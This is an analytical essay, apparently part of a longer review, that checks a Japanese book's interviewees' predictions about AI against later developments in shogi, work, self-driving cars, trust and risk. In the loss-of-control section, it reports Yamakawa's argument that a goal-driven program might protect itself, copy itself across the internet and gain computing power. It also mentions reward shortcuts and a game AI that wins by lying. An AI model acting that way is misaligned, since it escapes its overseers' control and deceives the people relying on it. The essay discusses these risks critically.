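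This counts against Yamakawa's suggestion that copying the brain's layout might be the fastest route. It doesn't refute his central hypothesis, because an AI modeled on the brain might still work. He was also right that a general AI has to reuse what it learns, and a language model does this far better than a big switch. But training one large network on very varied data can achieve much of what he hoped to get from the brain's architecture.

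Matsuo was right to bet on deep learning, but he was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Fluent chatbots came before robots that could tidy an ordinary home, one of his favorite examples. Language models also became good translators without the intermediate step through pictures that he described. Many current systems can turn sentences into pictures and back, so they pass his test of understanding years before his deadline, but many people would still deny that they understand anything. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some people think language models have passed it and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others think they haven't passed.

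Matsubara's views have held up best. Language models show intelligent behavior without closely imitating the human brain, much as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. They also partly combine the two kinds of intelligence that Yamakawa wanted to bring together, since they learn from data, like child AI, and can work through a chain of logical steps, like adult AI.

None of this settles whether a language model is conscious, though, because correct reasoning could come from a person, a conscious machine or a machine with no inner life. Matsubara might have predicted that some people would now say that translating or programming never needed real intelligence, which would be changing the standard after machines had met it. Asking for separate evidence of consciousness doesn't change the standard, because weak AI in the book's sense could always be brilliant at such tasks.

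## What did they expect AI to do to work, society and human safety?

Most of the book's social questions don't depend on strong AI, because a program without a self can beat a champion, take over part of someone's job or cause an accident. Yokota doesn't report what the interviewees told Toriumi about these subjects, but Habu, Matsuo, Yamakawa and Toriumi discussed them elsewhere, mostly within two or three years of the book.

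### Habu and the programs that play better

Professional shogi players met superhuman AI years before people in most other professions did. If chapter 5 is Habu's, he and Toriumi talked about "the day AI wants to play shogi". The same question came up in the Keidanren discussion in July 2017, when the cognitive scientist Yuichiro Anzai wondered whether an AI could ever have goals of its own, so that a shogi program might want to play. He thought it unlikely for the time being but wouldn't rule it out. Habu found the idea fascinating. Toriumi asked what strong AI might do to people, but Habu asked whether it would be right to make such a machine work 24 hours a day, all year round. He called this almost science fiction, but worth considering as long as the chance wasn't zero.

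Shogi programs had no desires of their own, but they were already changing Habu's profession. The latest program reportedly beat the previous year's about nine times in ten. Programs could play each other at one game a second. Nearly all of these games were meaningless to people, but a few contained brilliant ideas. Some of these ideas were openings that people had played 50 or 100 years earlier and later dismissed as bad.

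Habu thought the programs were even changing players' sense of beauty. A strong player can tell at a glance whether a position has a good shape, and seeing many computer moves widens the range of shapes that look acceptable. When the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric asked whether players understood why these moves were good, Habu said they probably didn't in any deep sense, but adopted what they could.

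He saw a similar problem with deep learning in general. The results were impressive, but nobody could see how a system had reached them, so he thought society would need a person or mechanism to explain them. He also questioned whether people should rely on AI completely, because it couldn't recognize anything missing from its training data.

Some of the limits he described were less convincing. He said a creative move often looks bad until 10 or 20 moves later, so a program will reject it too soon. But whether a program rejects such a move depends on how far it looks ahead and how well it judges positions, and both can improve. He also thought AI might do Nobel-class research one day but could never invent anything as silly as Funassyi, a popular mascot.

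By 2026 Habu had a more specific warning. In *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"), a short magazine piece from that April, he says that nearly all professionals now use AI in some way. When an opponent plays a move that their preparation with AI didn't cover, they suddenly face a position they don't know, and even experienced professionals then make mistakes more easily. Before AI, a player reached a position by thinking and could simply go on thinking, like someone climbing a mountain on foot. Habu compares players who leave the thinking to AI to someone dropped by helicopter at 1,000 meters and told to climb from there. He advises them to learn why a move is good and how the position came about.

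Habu adds that he isn't claiming that AI weakens human thinking. Someone who brings their own questions to it might learn in six months what used to take five years. He thinks using AI only to avoid tedious work is a waste, and suggests sometimes practicing without it, or arguing through a problem with other people and making mistakes together.

He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much more often players go wrong, or whether they would have handled the same positions better before AI. But his explanation is plausible, because memorized moves can take a player to a good position without the understanding needed to play it. A programmer who accepts code from an AI without understanding it has the same problem when the code breaks.

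### Jobs, industry and self-driving cars

Matsuo treated AI mainly as an industrial opportunity. In NIRA's 2015 collection, he argued that Japan needed AI more than countries with plenty of workers did, because its population was aging. He compared the situation to 1995, when the internet was new and the companies that would dominate it had not yet emerged. Japan's AI society had about 3,000 members, compared with about 5,000 in its international counterpart, and language was not a handicap because the work was about algorithms. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning.

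Yamakawa was less hopeful in his Dentsu-ho interview the same month. He estimated that Google already spent more than a trillion yen a year on research and development. Better AI made its advertising more profitable, and the profits paid for more AI. Japan had few companies with that kind of business. He also warned that machine learning would soon overtake programming robots by hand, a traditional Japanese strength.

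So far, Yamakawa's worry about money looks more justified than Matsuo's confidence. In the 2023 round table on AI and law, Toriumi said that two companies from his laboratory were building language models, but that Japan was following others and needed to produce something new. He complained that AI research seemed to come down to money. The strongest models of 2026 come from American companies, and the best ones that anyone can download come from China. However, Matsuo also wanted to combine deep learning with Japanese manufacturing, and competition over language models doesn't test that idea well.

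Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *人工知能と倫理* ("AI and ethics"), thought AI would remove tasks rather than whole jobs. They considered an account by the consultancy McKinsey, based on more than 2,000 tasks in 800 occupations, more accurate than an Oxford forecast that about half of all jobs could disappear. When automatic gates replaced punching tickets by hand, for example, station staff kept their jobs but did different work. The authors admitted that some people wouldn't be able to adapt and would need training or a new safety net. A growing economy would have more ways to redistribute income, which gave Japan another reason to compete.

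In 2017, Habu expected AI to become ordinary, as the ticket gates had. People resisted the gates a little at first and now hardly notice them.

Yamakawa expected larger changes. He compared a project to a horse-drawn carriage, with AI increasingly acting as the horse and people as the drivers. He thought recorded lectures might replace live ones, but students would still want someone to guide them personally. Later, a basic income might free people from having to work to survive, and work would become a form of self-expression. He warned that a badly managed transition could cause a lot of pain.

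The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one current measure of AI's ability to do paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent at high effort.

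This doesn't mean that AI can replace 41 percent of workers, because the index covers only remote work and a freelance project is larger than a task but smaller than a job. Still, the result makes McKinsey's distinction less comforting, since station staff had other duties to move on to, but a freelancer who makes a living from such projects may not. Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short on more than half of the projects, so clients need someone who can tell good work from bad, much like Yamakawa's driver.

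Habu thought self-driving cars would symbolize the new era, and that if they were introduced smoothly, people would accept AI more easily in other fields. Yamakawa, more cautious, thought society had to agree on their use, because a car can injure people who never chose to trust it, while a bad book recommendation from an AI harms only the reader.

Yamakawa also asked who should be blamed for an accident. An AI with property rights might pay compensation, and it could be built to explain what went wrong. But he thought that getting rid of the AI would leave most victims and their families unsatisfied, because only living humans can show responsibility by facing punishment. This is a good reason to hold a person or company responsible for the car, though it isn't evidence that the car is unsafe.

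### Misuse, loss of control and dependence

The interviewees discussed three dangers. People could misuse AI, lose control of it, or come to depend on it too much. Matsuo and Yamakawa both took misuse seriously, but they disagreed about loss of control.

Matsuo chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which started work in 2014, early by international standards. Matsuo and eight colleagues, including a science fiction novelist and a science writer, presented views on which the committee had nearly reached a consensus. They reported that almost all the experts in its discussions rejected the idea that AI itself was dangerous. Books about the singularity described an AI that keeps rewriting itself into something better, but nobody knew how to build one. Matsuo and his colleagues also cited Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning, who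 had complained that people confuse intelligence with traits that come from evolution, such as the will to survive and to dominate others. Another researcher, Andrew Ng, had compared the fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Matsuo gave a similar reason in the NIRA collection. He thought AI would always be a tool for people because it finds good ways to reach a goal that they have set. Even if AI surpassed the human brain, he found it hard to imagine AI building more AI.

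Yamakawa thought the danger lay in giving a tool a goal. His example of the chess program that protects itself drew on an argument by the American researcher Steve Omohundro. In the Dentsu-ho interview, he added that such a program might copy itself over the internet, acquire more computing power and become hostile to people in the process. This is a direct answer to LeCun and Bengio, because the program doesn't need an evolved will to survive. It doesn't need a self either, so an AI could be dangerous even if it is weak in the book's sense.

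Yamakawa thought it unrealistic to assume that a superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but he considered the possible damage too great to ignore. He expected the singularity to last years or decades, and hoped for a "soft" one that people would notice only afterwards, when more of them were living without working. He wanted researchers to have thoroughly studied how to control AI by the time it surpassed people.

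He also proposed giving advanced AI two main goals, the happiness of all and the survival of humanity. He thought these could conflict, because a more uniform society might be happier but also more vulnerable to extinction. He hoped AI would help decide how to balance them. But people have never agreed on this balance themselves, so they would need very good reasons to trust the AI's judgment before relying on it.

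The committee's paper was less dismissive than the opinions it reported. Matsuo and colleagues pointed out that experts have misjudged technologies before. They were persuaded by a 2016 paper from Google researchers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, about how AI could do harm by accident. Even an AI that doesn't improve itself might, for instance, pursue a wrong goal set by its designers, find a shortcut to its reward, or try something dangerous while learning.

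It was fair to say in 2016 that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI, but that was only a reason not to worry yet. AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, so Matsuo's doubt about AI building AI looks much weaker. Bengio has become one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger.

The committee considered misuse a more realistic and immediate risk. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a barricaded suspect with a bomb carried by a robot. The robot was remote-controlled, so it wasn't really AI, but the committee saw the incident as a reason to discuss military uses early. It suggested that Japan could become known for using AI peacefully. A month earlier, the committee had published a draft code of ethics with ten articles, including fairness, respect for privacy and a duty to warn of dangers. Yamakawa, too, compared the potential for misuse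 to that of nuclear technology and biotechnology.

Dependence can be emotional or intellectual, and Matsuo and colleagues thought the emotional kind got too little attention. People easily become attached to anything they can interact with, and some Japanese owners had held funerals for their robot dogs. A television program about Habu's exploration of AI had shown a man in China who was in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and couldn't stop using it. Matsuo and colleagues feared that such systems could persuade people to buy things or to do wrong.

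Habu's warning about preparation is about intellectual dependence. Kuniyoshi Sakai, a University of Tokyo professor who discussed AI with him in a magazine in spring 2017, shared this concern. According to the Foreign Press Center Japan's summary, *AI and Humans* (2017), Sakai feared that people who relied on AI for efficiency might lose the ability to make good decisions, and he thought the singularity would come when humans gave up.

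### Toriumi on trust

Toriumi's own work was about how people decide what to trust. In his January 2018 magazine article, he concluded from the game Werewolf that AI for games had reached a new stage where earning people's trust and entertaining them mattered as well as strength. Game theorists can explain long-term trust by repeated dealings and returned favors, but Werewolf players have only a few minutes to decide whom to believe. Toriumi wasn't sure how they decided, and he invited psychologists to join his project.

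Toriumi's research could help explain why people trust a machine, but it can't show that they are right to. A program playing a werewolf, for example, does well when people believe its lies. That is harmless in a game, but the same ability worried Matsuo's committee.

By 2023, he was more concerned about AI that people trust without thinking. In the round table, he explained that a news site recommends articles its readers are likely to click on, because clicks bring in advertising money. Readers get articles that interest them, so both sides benefit in the short term. But some readers may stop seeing political news at all, and others may drift into conspiracy theories.

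Toriumi's idea of "information health" is based on a comparison with food. People sometimes turn down a tasty meal for their health, so perhaps they could learn to choose information in the same way. He and the Keio University professor Tatsuhiko Yamamoto had first called for a "digital diet", but dropped the name because it sounded like cutting down on information. The comparison is imperfect because people can see what they eat but not which articles an algorithm has left out. Toriumi had built tools that showed Twitter users how balanced their information was. They stopped working when the company, now X, began charging researchers for data, and he said he would need about 10 million yen a year to restart them.

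Toriumi accepted that the law should restrict some uses of AI, but warned that hasty rules could be out of date within five or ten years. When the chair mentioned reports of people who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, he replied that nobody bans cars after every accident, though he would be concerned if chatbots led to tens of thousands of deaths a year. He thought it might be best to keep chatbots away from children and let adults use them at their own risk. But cars are an odd example for someone wary of rules, because we accept them only with driving licenses, speed limits and safety standards.

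Toriumi thought people would accept a system if they trusted it, and that whether it was AI mattered little. Travelers, for example, let a machine check their faces at passport control without insisting on a human officer. Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in South Korea, objected that medicine and law are different because patients and clients put themselves in another person's hands. Toriumi wasn't convinced, and suggested that if people at a public office mainly want a patient explanation, a face on a screen could give them one. That might be enough for a change of address, but after a wrong diagnosis a patient also needs someone to hold responsible, as Yamakawa had argued about self-driving cars.
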